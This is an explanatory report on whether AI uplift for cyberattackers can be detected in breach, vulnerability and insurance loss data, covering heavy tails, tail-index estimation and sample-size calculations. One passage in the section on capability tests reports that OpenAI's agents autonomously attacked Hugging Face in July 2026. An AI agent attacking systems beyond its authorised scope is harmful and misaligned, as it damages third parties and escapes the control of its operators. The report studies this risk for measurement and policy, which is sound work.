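# Detecting AI's effect on cyberattacks in heavy-tailed loss data

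## What would AI uplift for attackers look like in cyber loss data?

Cyber loss data are records of attacks on computer systems and the harm they caused. They include firms' insurance claims, databases of personal data breaches, and lists of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Insurers use these records to set prices, and governments use them to decide which defences to fund. AI systems can now find software flaws and help attackers exploit them. If attackers gain much from this, the gain should eventually appear in the loss data.

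News coverage already suggests that AI has helped attackers, but it is a poor measure because a bad month can also come from chance or from journalists paying closer attention. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents in October 2026, many of them involving AI, and noted that some experts had begun to speak of a "Black October".

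Offensive uplift is how much more attackers achieve with AI than they would without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. If a chatbot explains a hacking manual that anyone can download, the uplift is only what the chatbot adds to the manual.

AI companies use the same idea in their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its cyber threshold at "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, enough to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The company proposes to measure this with uplift studies, controlled trials that compare groups with and without access to the model.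 It does not specify how much uplift counts as material.

### Why capability tests are not enough

An uplift study has a control group, which insurance data will never have, but it doesn't involve real attackers. A test can show that a model finds flaws, or that volunteers work faster with it, but not whether criminals will adopt the model, whom they will attack with it or how much damage will follow. For these reasons, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calls capability assessments "an imperfect proxy" for risk. In public policy, the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* similarly proposes judging cybersecurity more by financial loss, disruption and physical damage than by internal measures such as the number of vulnerabilities discovered.

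However, Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that looking at harms alone "breeds fatalism", and they favour a causal model that also includes the security measures firms take. The warning also applies to AI, since a rise in losses alone is not enough to identify its cause.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Most of the evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and from threat intelligence, which is what security firms and AI developers learn by watching attackers. These sources rarely allow a confident attribution, since an apparent rise in attacks could come from AI helping attackers or from defenders getting better at noticing them.

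Tests don't fill the gap either, according to Bengio and colleagues. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. It can understate the danger if the model gets stuck where a human partner could easily have helped, or if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. Most evaluations also test isolated skills rather than a whole attack. The report's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world is now out of date. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack shows what AI agents can do outside a laboratory, but it doesn't answer the question about total harm.

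### From attempt to claim

An attack passes through several stages before it appears in loss data. The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting company, shows most of them, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the dates. On March 6, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications, announced a flaw in it that was listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application, and on May 13 attackers began exploiting the flaw there. Equifax took 76 days to notice. The attackers took records on about 148 million Americans, and the company later paid at least $380 million to compensate users.

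Some attempts succeed and are discovered by the victim after a long wait, but most stop earlier and leave little behind. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) observes that almost-successful attacks seem to appear in breach databases less often than data left exposed by accident. It adds that financial risk databases often require a minimum loss for inclusion, which excludes near misses altogether.

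Victims that discover a breach do not always report it. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) sorts data breaches into four levels: those nobody has detected, those the victim has detected, those the victim has notified to customers or authorities, and those that have become public. Many breaches never become public even after notification. In 2014 the attorneys general of four US states published the notification letters they received. Those states had 14% of American firms but about 40% of the breaches in a leading national list, or roughly four times as many listed breaches per firm as the rest of the country. Attackers may have somewhat preferred California, one of the four states, but hardly by enough to explain the whole difference.

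British figures also suggest under-reporting. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom of information requests to count the incidents that operators of essential services had reported under a mandatory scheme, and found 30 cybersecurity incidents for 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the year to August 2024. The two counts cover somewhat different organisations and periods, so the gap is only a rough guide to under-reporting. Ali and Hicks also cite an estimate that about 3% of incidents become public. Reports can also overstate the number of separate breaches, since five of the 30 came from Scottish health boards affected by a single breach at one supplier.

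Somebody must then enter the report in a database, which *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) lists as a separate step, following earlier work by Sasha Romanosky. An insurance claim doesn't require public disclosure, but the firm needs a policy that covers the loss, and the loss must exceed the deductible, the part the firm has agreed to bear itself.

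### Reported losses as a product

These stages can go into one line of arithmetic:

reported losses = exposure × attempts per target × chance of success × severity × chance of being reported

Exposure is how much there is to attack or insure, such as the number of firms, policies, systems or records. Severity is the size of one incident, in money or in records exposed. Without severity, the product gives the number of reported incidents instead of losses. Frequency is the number of reported incidents in a given period, where possible per unit of exposure, so that growth in the number of firms online isn't mistaken for a rise in crime. For insurance data, the last factor becomes the chance that an incident leads to a claim.

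Risk analysts have multiplied similar factors for some time. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) calculates risk from the frequency of threats, the target's susceptibility and the magnitude of the loss. Murray and colleagues instead use the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Attackers times attempts per attacker equals targets times attempts per target. Neither scheme needs a factor for reporting, because both describe the harm itself rather than the losses recorded in a database.

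Suppose AI lets attackers try three times as often, but the extra attempts are cruder, so the chance of success per attempt halves. Incidents then rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 firms and compares it with a year in which attackers behave as before but a new law makes victims report more incidents.

| | Before | AI changes the attacks | Only reporting changes |
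|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per firm per year | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Chance of being reported | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The bottom row alone is not enough to tell the last two columns apart. The rise from 20 to 30 could also be due to chance, and a test's statistical power is the probability that it would detect a real change of that size. Even a perfect count of incidents would not give the uplift directly, because it must be compared with the number there would have been that year without AI. If better defences would have cut incidents from 200 to 150 without AI, but there were 300, then AI doubled them.

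Dollar losses can change quite differently from incident counts. Suppose the original 200 incidents cost $500,000 each, and the 100 new ones hit small firms and cost $50,000 each. The number of incidents rises by 50%, but actual losses rise by only 5%, from $100 million to $105 million, and average severity falls from $500,000 to $350,000.

An analysis should also account for the chance that an incident is reported, which differs between small and large incidents, partly because of reporting laws. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) compares Washington, whose attorney general requires reports only of breaches that affect more than 500 residents, with Indiana, which requires reports of all breaches. Breaches above that size make up 90% of those published in Washington and 7% of those published in Indiana.

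The effect on the product can be large. Suppose 90 incidents cost $100,000 each and 5% of them become known, while 10 incidents cost $10 million each and half of them become known. On average, the database then holds 9.5% of the incidents but 46% of the losses, so an analyst who multiplied total losses by 9.5% would underestimate the losses in the database by a factor of almost five. If AI doubled the number of small attacks, reported losses would grow by less than 1%.

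### The traces AI could leave

Murray and colleagues distinguish volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims). They modelled nine kinds of attack and found that no single factor accounted for the increase in risk. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed. These results rest on estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts, so they are not evidence of what has happened, but they suggest that tracking only one measure would be a mistake.

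The most obvious sign of AI uplift would be more incidents. Murphy and Stone argue that the supply of skilled human labour has limited the number of attacks, and that there have always been far more vulnerable firms than people able to attack them. In the simplest version of this argument, an attack is worth launching when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. With a 2% chance of success and a cost of $5,000, the payoff must exceed $250,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the payoff only has to exceed $25,000.

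The same arithmetic would also lead attackers to new kinds of victim. Murphy and Stone point to what they call trailing-edge organizations, firms with old software and few security staff that have been safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them. Many firms could fit this description. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They also argue that if attackers have held back to avoid provoking governments, that restraint will be hard to keep up once many more people can attack. These predictions are based on incentives, but they are specific enough to check, because the mix of victims could shift towards small firms even in a year when the total stayed flat.

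Larger incidents could come from target uplift, or from attackers using AI to find the most valuable data after they break in. This effect is harder to detect because cyber losses have a heavy tail. Very large events are common enough to dominate total losses, so a handful of them can move a year's average with or without AI. Many small new victims would meanwhile pull the average down.

AI could also make exploitation faster. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can use the fix and the CVE entry to find the flaw and attack systems that haven't been patched. When WannaCry struck in 2017, causing more than $4 billion of damage, Microsoft's patch had been out for about two months and public code demonstrating the exploit for about one. Murphy and Stone expect attackers using AI to turn such disclosures into working attacks much sooner. A firm that took three weeks to install the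 patch was safe from WannaCry, but it would have been vulnerable if the attack had come one week after the patch's release.

No single source covers all of this. Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, come closest to covering the attempt stage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the official American list. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear action users can take to address it. Failed attempts count as use, even against a decoy system set up to catch attackers, but scanning for vulnerable machines and demonstration code do not. The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of more than 2,500 flaws, over 130% more than CISA's, according to its documentation. The dates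 in such lists can show faster exploitation, but the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because each flaw gets one entry whether attackers used it once or against 100,000 firms.

Breach databases cover incidents that have been reported. AI uplift could appear in them as more incidents, larger ones (usually measured in records exposed, seldom in money) and new kinds of victim. They leave out incidents that were never detected or reported, and contain little about failed attempts.

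Insurance claims come at the end of the chain, once the harm has been measured in money. An insurer also knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate claims per policy, whereas a breach database doesn't count the firms that could have been breached. But claims data omit attacks on uninsured firms, which probably include many of the small, badly defended firms that Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring within attackers' reach.

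## How heavy are the tails of cyber losses, and why does that matter?

A few very large incidents dominate total recorded cyber losses. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, examined 4,667 incidents from 2008 to 2020 with a known financial loss, using the data company Advisen's commercial database. About 85% of the incidents cost less than $2 million each. The costliest 0.5%, about two dozen incidents, cost about as much as all the others combined.

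Insurance claims show a similar concentration. AXA XL's *Large loss claims account for 88% of all its global cyber losses* (2025) draws on more than 300 of the insurer's own claims. The 88% is the share of losses over a decade that came from claims above $1 million. AXA XL insures mid-sized and large companies, so its claims are probably larger than those of an insurer of small firms. A share above a single cut-off also doesn't show how quickly the chance of a loss falls as losses get larger, which is what the tail index measures.

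### The power law and its index

The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law:

P(X > x) = (u / x)^a, for x of at least u

Here X is the size of an incident, u is the threshold above which the law applies, and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Losses above $100 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $10 million if the index is 2, but only five times rarer if it is 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5.

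The index also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Suppose losses are grouped into bands, each ten times larger than the last ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on). With an index of 0.7, each band contains a fifth as many incidents as the band below it, but each incident costs ten times as much on average, so the band adds twice as much to the expected total. The total therefore grows without limit as bands are added, and the mean is infinite. At an index of exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, so the mean is still infinite. Above 1, the contributions shrink from band to band and the mean is finite. The variance depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from band to band, so it is infinite for any index of 2 or below.

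Any real set of losses has a finite average, but if the model's mean is infinite, that average never settles, because a new record loss eventually pushes it up again. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, point out that cumulative losses then grow faster than time, roughly as time to the power 1/a, where a is the tail index. With an index of 0.7, a typical ten-year total is about 27 times a typical one-year total, so average losses per year seem to have almost tripled even though nothing about the attacks has changed.

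### Estimating the index

One way to estimate the index, a, is to rank the losses from largest to smallest and plot the logarithm of each loss's rank against the logarithm of its size. If the losses follow a power law, the points lie close to a straight line with slope −a, which can be estimated by least squares. With an index of 0.7, the largest loss is typically about 27 times the tenth largest.

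Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, compare this method with several others, including the Hill estimator, which practitioners use most. The Hill estimator takes the k losses above the threshold u and averages the logarithms of their ratios to it:

1/a = [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)] / k

Suppose five losses of $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million, $10 million and $60 million exceed a threshold of $1 million. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold average 1.78, so the estimated tail index is 1/1.78, or 0.56. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 0.25, which is large because there are only five losses. If the analyst left out the $60 million loss, the estimate would rise to 0.84.

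The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A high threshold leaves few losses and a large standard error, while a low one includes smaller losses that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate. The usual advice is to try many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stays steady.

The tail index of cyber losses isn't always constant across loss sizes. In the data of Shevchenko and colleagues, 5% of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. These shares imply an index of about 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million and about 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion, though the second estimate relies on only about eight losses above $1 billion.

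A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, would produce this kind of drift. Its tail is also heavy, but it becomes gradually lighter as losses get larger, and its mean and variance are always finite. Shevchenko and colleagues fitted a log-normal with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times the median. If losses followed this distribution exactly, the Hill estimator would give an index of about 0.53 for losses above $1 million, 0.70 above $10 million and 0.88 above $100 million. An analyst who tried only one threshold could mistake any of these for the index of a power law.

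### Are large breaches getting larger?

Most of the early research measured breaches by the number of personal records exposed, because few victims published their costs. Maillart and Sornette studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. For breaches of more than 70,000 identities, they estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The database contained fewer small breaches than the power law predicted, which they attributed to incomplete reporting. A lower threshold would have given a lower index, partly because unreported small breaches were missing from the data.

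They found no sign that the distribution was changing. The number of reported breaches grew rapidly until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the mix of large and small breaches stayed the same throughout. It was also similar across businesses, schools, governments and medical organisations.

Two later studies of largely the same period disagreed about whether this was still true. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) merged two databases and examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between January 2007 and April 2015. Such breaches made up less than a tenth of all events but over 99% of the exposed records. Their frequency stayed roughly constant, but the estimated tail index fell from 0.57 to 0.37, which means the largest breaches dominated the total even more.

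Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no increase in the size or frequency of data breaches. They used a public list of American breaches from 2005 to September 2015, of which 2,253 had a record count. Letting the typical breach size change over time did not improve their model's fit enough to justify the extra parameters. They also showed how easily a trend can appear by accident. Average breach size seemed to have risen since 2013 when they plotted it by year, but the rise was far from obvious when they plotted it by month or quarter.

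The two results conflict less than they seem to. Edwards and colleagues modelled breaches of every size, most of them small, so a change confined to the very largest would barely affect their estimate of the typical breach. They tried more than 20 distributions on the whole range of sizes. Only the log-normal passed their test, and even it departed from the data in the far tail, which Wheatley and colleagues studied. The 2015 study also included breaches outside the United States.

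*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, which Wheatley and Sornette wrote with Annette Hofmann, revisited the question with American data up to September 2017. This time they separated hacks by outsiders from lost laptops, accidental disclosures and thefts by insiders. For all types combined, the frequency of large breaches was still flat. But hacks had become more common, and the number of very large ones had risen fastest. Hacks of more than 10,000 records rose by 8% a year and those of more than a million by 19%. Over twelve years, those rates multiply the counts by about 2.5 and 8.

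The index for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Each estimate used a moving window of 50 hacks, which gives standard errors of roughly 0.09 at the start and 0.05 at the end, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is stronger evidence about attackers than the flat overall trend, because accidents and lost hardware can hide a change in hacking. But it also makes AI uplift harder to identify, because hacks were already becoming larger and more frequent well before attackers had today's AI models. Anyone who simply compared recent years with the 2000s would attribute to AI a trend that began without it.

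### Money instead of records

Insurers and governments care more about money than about records, and the tail index can differ between the two. If the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power b, the index for money is the index for records divided by b. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* cites an estimate of 0.76 for b, based on breaches of moderate size, and another of 0.3 from data that include much larger ones. An index of 0.7 for records would then be about 0.92 for money with the first estimate and 2.3 with the second. At 2.3, both the average and the variance are finite.

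Direct estimates don't support this reassuring conclusion. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, applied the Hill estimator to financial losses in the Advisen database, for each industry and each type of incident. Most of the estimates were below 0.5, which implies an infinite mean. The results may conflict partly because cost depends on much more than the number of records. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two, and extortion or a network outage can be expensive even if nobody steals any data.

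For their estimates in money, Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of the database's 132,126 events, because the rest lacked a loss figure or details about the company. Events with a published cost are probably not typical, and may well include too many lawsuits and fines, which leave a public record of the amount.

The choice of method also strongly affects the estimated tail index. For 668 losses in the information industry, Peters and colleagues obtained indices from about 0.09 to 0.26 with different estimators. These figures are probably too low to describe the tail, because the calculation assumes that the power law starts at the smallest recorded loss, one dollar. The threefold range still shows that the data constrain the index only weakly without a well-chosen threshold.

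Peters and colleagues then questioned the largest losses. A reported loss of $1 billion is often a rounded figure, and the victim may never pay all of it. They re-estimated the tail index with a version of the Hill estimator that leaves out the largest losses. If the data followed a power law and the largest figures were accurate, this should have made little difference. But in two industries, finance and administrative services, the index rose above 1, so the mean became finite. They also calculated the premium a company worth $1 billion would be willing to pay to insure a tenth of its wealth. Leaving out the largest losses cut this premium by up to 86% in finance and 93% in administrative services. In three other industries the tail stayed heavy, but the premium fell by as much as 99%.

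This casts serious doubt on precise values of the index, though it is only weak evidence that the tail is light. Some of the largest recorded losses are surely wrong, but others are accurate, and an insurer that ignored them would overlook the events most likely to ruin it.

### Do small and catastrophic events follow the same law?

Some events hit many organisations at once, as when attackers exploit a flaw in a product that thousands of firms use. If small events of this kind follow the same power law as catastrophes, analysts can use the many small ones to estimate how often a catastrophe will occur. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They define "cats", insurers' shorthand for catastrophes, as events that cost at least $1 billion, and "kittens" as smaller events with at least two victims.

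An existing catalogue listed only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, too few to test a distribution. Henderson and colleagues instead used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and had a Google language model pick out those that shared a cause. This gave them more than 150 events, including four catastrophes, from over 5,000 claims. When they checked 300 of these claims by hand, they found four errors.

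They measured each event by its number of victims and adjusted for years in which they had fewer claims. They estimated a tail index of 0.74, close to Maillart and Sornette's figure for stolen identities, so raising the size threshold tenfold makes events above it about 5.5 times rarer. The paper gives 1.74, which is the exponent of the probability density and is always one higher than the tail index. To test the fit, they generated samples from the power law, and about half of these fitted it worse than the real data did. A single power law is therefore plausible, but a log-normal fitted about as well.

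The evidence is weaker for the largest events. The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. The attack on CDK Global, a supplier of software to car dealers, was one of the four catastrophes but ranked seventh by number of victims. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, the 2023 MOVEit breach, would occur about once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. If the true distribution is log-normal, such events are even rarer. The study also leaves out incidents with a single victim, so it doesn't show that ordinary claims follow the same distribution.

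### What an index of 0.7 does to a yearly total

How different could total losses be in two years with the same large number of incidents, if each loss is drawn independently from the same power law with an index of 0.7 and no upper limit?

The largest incident of each year gives a first idea. The chance that next year's largest is at least r times this year's is 1/(1 + r^a). That is 38% for a doubling and 17% for a tenfold rise. Totals are somewhat steadier, because they also include all the smaller incidents. When the index is below 1, the total of many losses approaches what mathematicians call a positive stable distribution, and the ratio of two such totals has an exact formula:

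P(ratio > r) = [π/2 − arctan((r^a + cos πa) / sin πa)] / (πa)

For a tail index of 0.7, next year's total has a 30% chance of being at least double this year's and an 8% chance of being at least ten times as large. Anyone can check this by simulating many pairs of years and comparing the two totals in each pair. Each year's total is the sum of a few hundred losses, and each loss is a random number between 0 and 1 raised to the power −1/0.7.

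The table also includes two lower indices. An index of 0.5 is near the top of the range Malavasi and colleagues found for monetary losses, and 0.37 is Wheatley and colleagues' 2015 estimate for exposed records.

| Tail index | Chance that the total at least doubles | Chance that it rises at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 19% |
| 0.37 | 43% | 28% |

Falls are as likely as rises, so with an index of 0.7 the total has a 30% chance of at least doubling and a 30% chance of at least halving. It stays within a factor of two only 40% of the time. The total would have to rise about nineteenfold for the probability of a rise that large happening by chance to fall below 5%.

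If AI doubled the number of incidents in the second year, the chance that total losses at least double would rise from 30% to about 59%. An analyst who saw losses double would therefore have only weak evidence of a change, because losses at least double in 30% of years without one.

Yearly totals vary less when the size of each loss has an upper limit. Attackers can't steal more records than a victim holds, and an insurer doesn't pay more than the policy limit. With a limit, the mean and variance are both finite. Wheatley and colleagues counted about 75 large breaches a year and estimated a maximum breach size of roughly 200 million records. If we combine these figures with a tail index of 0.7 and their threshold of 50,000 records, the standard deviation of a year's total is about 70% of its mean. The chance that the total doubles is still roughly one in five, but a tenfold rise is very unlikely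 because it would usually take several breaches near the maximum in the same year.

The benefit is much smaller when the limit is very high. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* forecast the number of records that hackers would expose in the United States in the second half of 2018. It used a limit of 10 billion records per breach and an index of 0.35. The median forecast was 0.5 billion records, but the mean was 1.6 billion and the standard deviation was 2.6 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The provisional count was about 4.5 billion. The paper describes this count as close to the median, but it is nine times the median in the paper's table.

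The limit is also hard to estimate because it depends on the size of the largest data collections, which keep growing. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues expected their maximum of 200 million records to rise by half within five years. The data for the later paper, which end in September 2017, already include a breach of 3 billion records.

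## How many incidents are needed to detect a change?

Suppose a database lists 20 incidents one year and 30 the next. If incidents are independent, two years with the same underlying rate will show a gap this large about 16% of the time. A rise from 200 to 300 is also 50%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

A statistical test raises a false alarm when it reports a change that didn't happen. All the examples below use a false alarm rate of 5%, split equally between apparent rises and apparent falls (a "two-sided" test). They also use a statistical power of 80%, which means the test misses a real change one time in five. The smallest detectable change is the smallest real change that a test catches 80% of the time.

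These percentages are conventions. *Design considerations*, an International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) chapter on planning cancer studies, adds that the size of increase worth detecting is also partly arbitrary. For AI, a government might care about a 20% rise in attacks, while an insurer with a comfortable margin might care only about a doubling.

When a test has too little data, a non-significant result can easily be mistaken for evidence that nothing has changed. Another chapter published by IARC describes a trial whose results were consistent with a survival proportion up to 22% higher, or 2% lower, under the new treatment than under the standard one. These results ruled out the new treatment being much worse, but not its being useless or very good. A report that cyber claims show "no significant increase" could likewise be based on too little data to detect one.

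### Counting incidents

The number of independent incidents in a period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A yearly count that averages 100 incidents therefore has a standard deviation of 10, and one that averages 400 has a standard deviation of 20.

Because the spread of a count depends on its average, the square roots of counts are easier to compare than the counts themselves. The square root of a Poisson count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the average, as long as the average isn't very small. *A mathematical framework for raw counts of single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* (2020) uses this property to study gene activity, and the property works equally well for cyber incidents.

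Let m be the average count in the first period, and suppose the true rate then rises by a factor of r, so the second period averages rm. The expected difference between the square roots of the two counts is √m × (√r − 1). Each square root has a variance of 1/4, so their difference has a variance of 1/2 and a standard error of √(1/2), or about 0.71.

For a 5% two-sided test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in total. This gives

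√m × (√r − 1) = 2.80 × √(1/2)

and, after squaring both sides and solving for m,

m = 7.85 / (2 × (√r − 1)²)

Detecting a 10% rise requires about 1,650 incidents in the baseline period, compared with 430 for a 20% rise, 78 for a 50% rise and 23 for a doubling. Halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the number of incidents needed.

If a source has only 23 incidents per period, a test would detect a 20% rise about one time in ten, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. Results that did reach significance would greatly exaggerate the rise. If the first period had exactly 23 incidents, the second would need at least 39, a 70% rise, to be significantly different.

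Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated several ways of comparing two counts in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*. Among five tests based on a normal approximation, a version of the square-root test that first adds 3/8 to each count had false alarm rates closest to the intended 5%. The traditional exact test's false alarm rate was often below 4%, which makes it somewhat less likely to detect a real difference.

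Their tests also allow for unequal exposure. In one of their medical examples, women taking hormones after menopause had 30 cases of heart disease in 54,309 person-years, while women not taking them had 60 cases in 51,478 person-years. The difference in rates is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An insurer could make the same comparison with claims and policy-years, though a significant result wouldn't identify the cause in either case.

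A longer baseline also helps, and there are many more years of data from before capable AI than from after. If the old rate were known exactly, the formula would require 215 incidents per period instead of 430 to detect a 20% rise. More old data cannot lower the requirement any further, and the benefit depends on the old rate being stable, which it was not for hacking.

### When one supplier produces a hundred incidents

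Cyber incidents often aren't independent. One flaw or compromised supplier can hit many firms in the same week, so the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. This is called overdispersion, and it is usually measured by the variance divided by the mean. If this ratio is 3, the square root of a count has about three times its Poisson variance, and an analyst needs about three times as many incidents to detect the same change.

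*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* measured overdispersion in six-month counts of American hacks of more than 10,000 records. The overdispersion factor rose from about 2 in 2005 to 3.5 in 2017. At 3.5, detecting a 50% rise requires about 270 incidents in the baseline period, compared with 78 without overdispersion. Detecting a 20% rise requires about 1,500 instead of 430.

By 2017 there were about 77 such hacks a year. Comparing one year with the next could detect a 50% rise if the hacks were independent, but only at least a doubling given the measured overdispersion. The study was able to detect growth of 8% a year because it fitted a trend to 623 hacks over almost 13 years.

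An attack on a shared supplier is the extreme case. A database might average 500 single-firm incidents a year, plus supplier attacks that occur once a year on average and hit 100 firms each. It would have about 500 incidents in a year with no supplier attack and about 700 in a year with two. The average is 600, but the variance is 500 + 100² = 10,500, so the overdispersion factor is 17.5. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 7,500 incidents before the change, which is more than 12 years of data, and slightly more incidents after it.

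If the analyst counts each supplier attack as one event, the database has about 501 independent events a year, and one year of data on each side of the change is enough. The analyst can then study the number of victims per event separately, as a measure of size. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* notes that both ways of counting are possible and that listing the affected clients separately gives a richer description. The separate list is richer, but it is a poor basis for detecting a change in frequency unless it also records which incidents share a cause.

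Supplier attacks are common enough to matter. The same paper cites a survey of 600 firms in which 44% had at some point suffered a significant breach through a vendor. The number of victims per attack also varies enormously. Henderson and colleagues estimated a tail index of 0.74 for victims per event, so an overdispersion factor for victim counts would depend mostly on the largest event in the data.

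Collecting more incidents from the same period doesn't always make a change detectable. In the model fitted to the hacks, a six-month count with average m has variance m + m²/14.8, so its standard deviation never falls below about 26% of the average, however large m is. A bigger database covering the same six months would include more victims of the same attack campaigns, so the analyst needs more periods as well as more incidents.

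*Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) gives formulas for this kind of model, called negative binomial. In its simulations, a simpler method that estimates a single overdispersion factor didn't control false alarms well. It also found that ignoring differences in how long each patient was followed made the calculated sample size 3% to 10% too small. Insurance policies that start or end partway through a year could cause a similar error, though it is minor compared with the effect of a supplier attack.

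### Detecting a heavier tail

AI could also make very large incidents more common without changing the total number much, which would lower the tail index, a. With k losses above the threshold, the Hill estimate of a has a standard error of a/√k, so its natural logarithm has a standard error of 1/√k. If two periods each have k losses above the threshold, the difference between the logarithms of their estimates has a standard error of √(2/k).

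As with counts, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors:

ln(a₁/a₂) = 2.80 × √(2/k)

k = 15.7 / (ln(a₁/a₂))²

Detecting a fall in the tail index from 0.7 to 0.6 requires about 660 tail events in each period. Detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 requires about 140, and detecting a fall by half requires 33.

The first of these changes looks small but would make billion-dollar losses twice as common. With a threshold of $1 million, the share of tail events above $1 billion is 1,000^(−0.7), or 0.8%, when the index is 0.7, and 1.6% when it is 0.6. Among 660 tail events, the expected number above $1 billion would rise from about five to about ten.

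An analyst who counts billion-dollar losses instead of using the index needs 23 of them in the baseline period to detect a doubling, which means waiting for about 2,900 tail events. Using the index requires far fewer tail events because it includes the smaller ones, but it assumes that one power law describes the whole range.

These formulas explain how *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* could detect a change in the tail of hacking breaches with windows of only 50 events. A window of that size can detect a fall from 0.65 to about 0.37, which is about as large as the fall the study found. It would probably have missed a fall to 0.55.

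### When larger losses look like more losses

A power law has an odd property that makes frequency and severity hard to separate. Suppose that every loss becomes c times larger, perhaps because attackers use AI to demand higher ransoms, and the number of attacks stays the same. If the original chance of a loss above x was (u/x)^a, the new chance is

P(cX > x) = P(X > x/c) = (cu/x)^a = c^a × (u/x)^a

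Multiplying every loss by c puts c^a times as many losses above a fixed threshold, where a is the tail index. The distribution of those losses stays the same, because the factor c^a is the same at every size. With a tail index of 0.7, doubling every loss therefore looks the same above the threshold as a 62% rise in the number of attacks, since 2^0.7 is about 1.62. The average, median and tail index of the losses above the threshold would not show that losses had grown.

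*When Inflation Causes No Increase in Claim Amounts* (Brazauskas, Jones and Zitikis, 2009) describes a real case in which a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, tried to measure inflation in its losses and found none. It only received reports of losses above a fixed deductible, and these had almost the same distribution every year.

Brazauskas and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated data. They generated about 1,000 losses a year for ten years, with a tail index of 2 and 5% annual inflation. The average of all losses rose from 1.98 to 3.05. Among losses above a fixed deductible of 5, the average was 9.87 in the first year and 9.85 in the last, but their number rose from 37 to 92.

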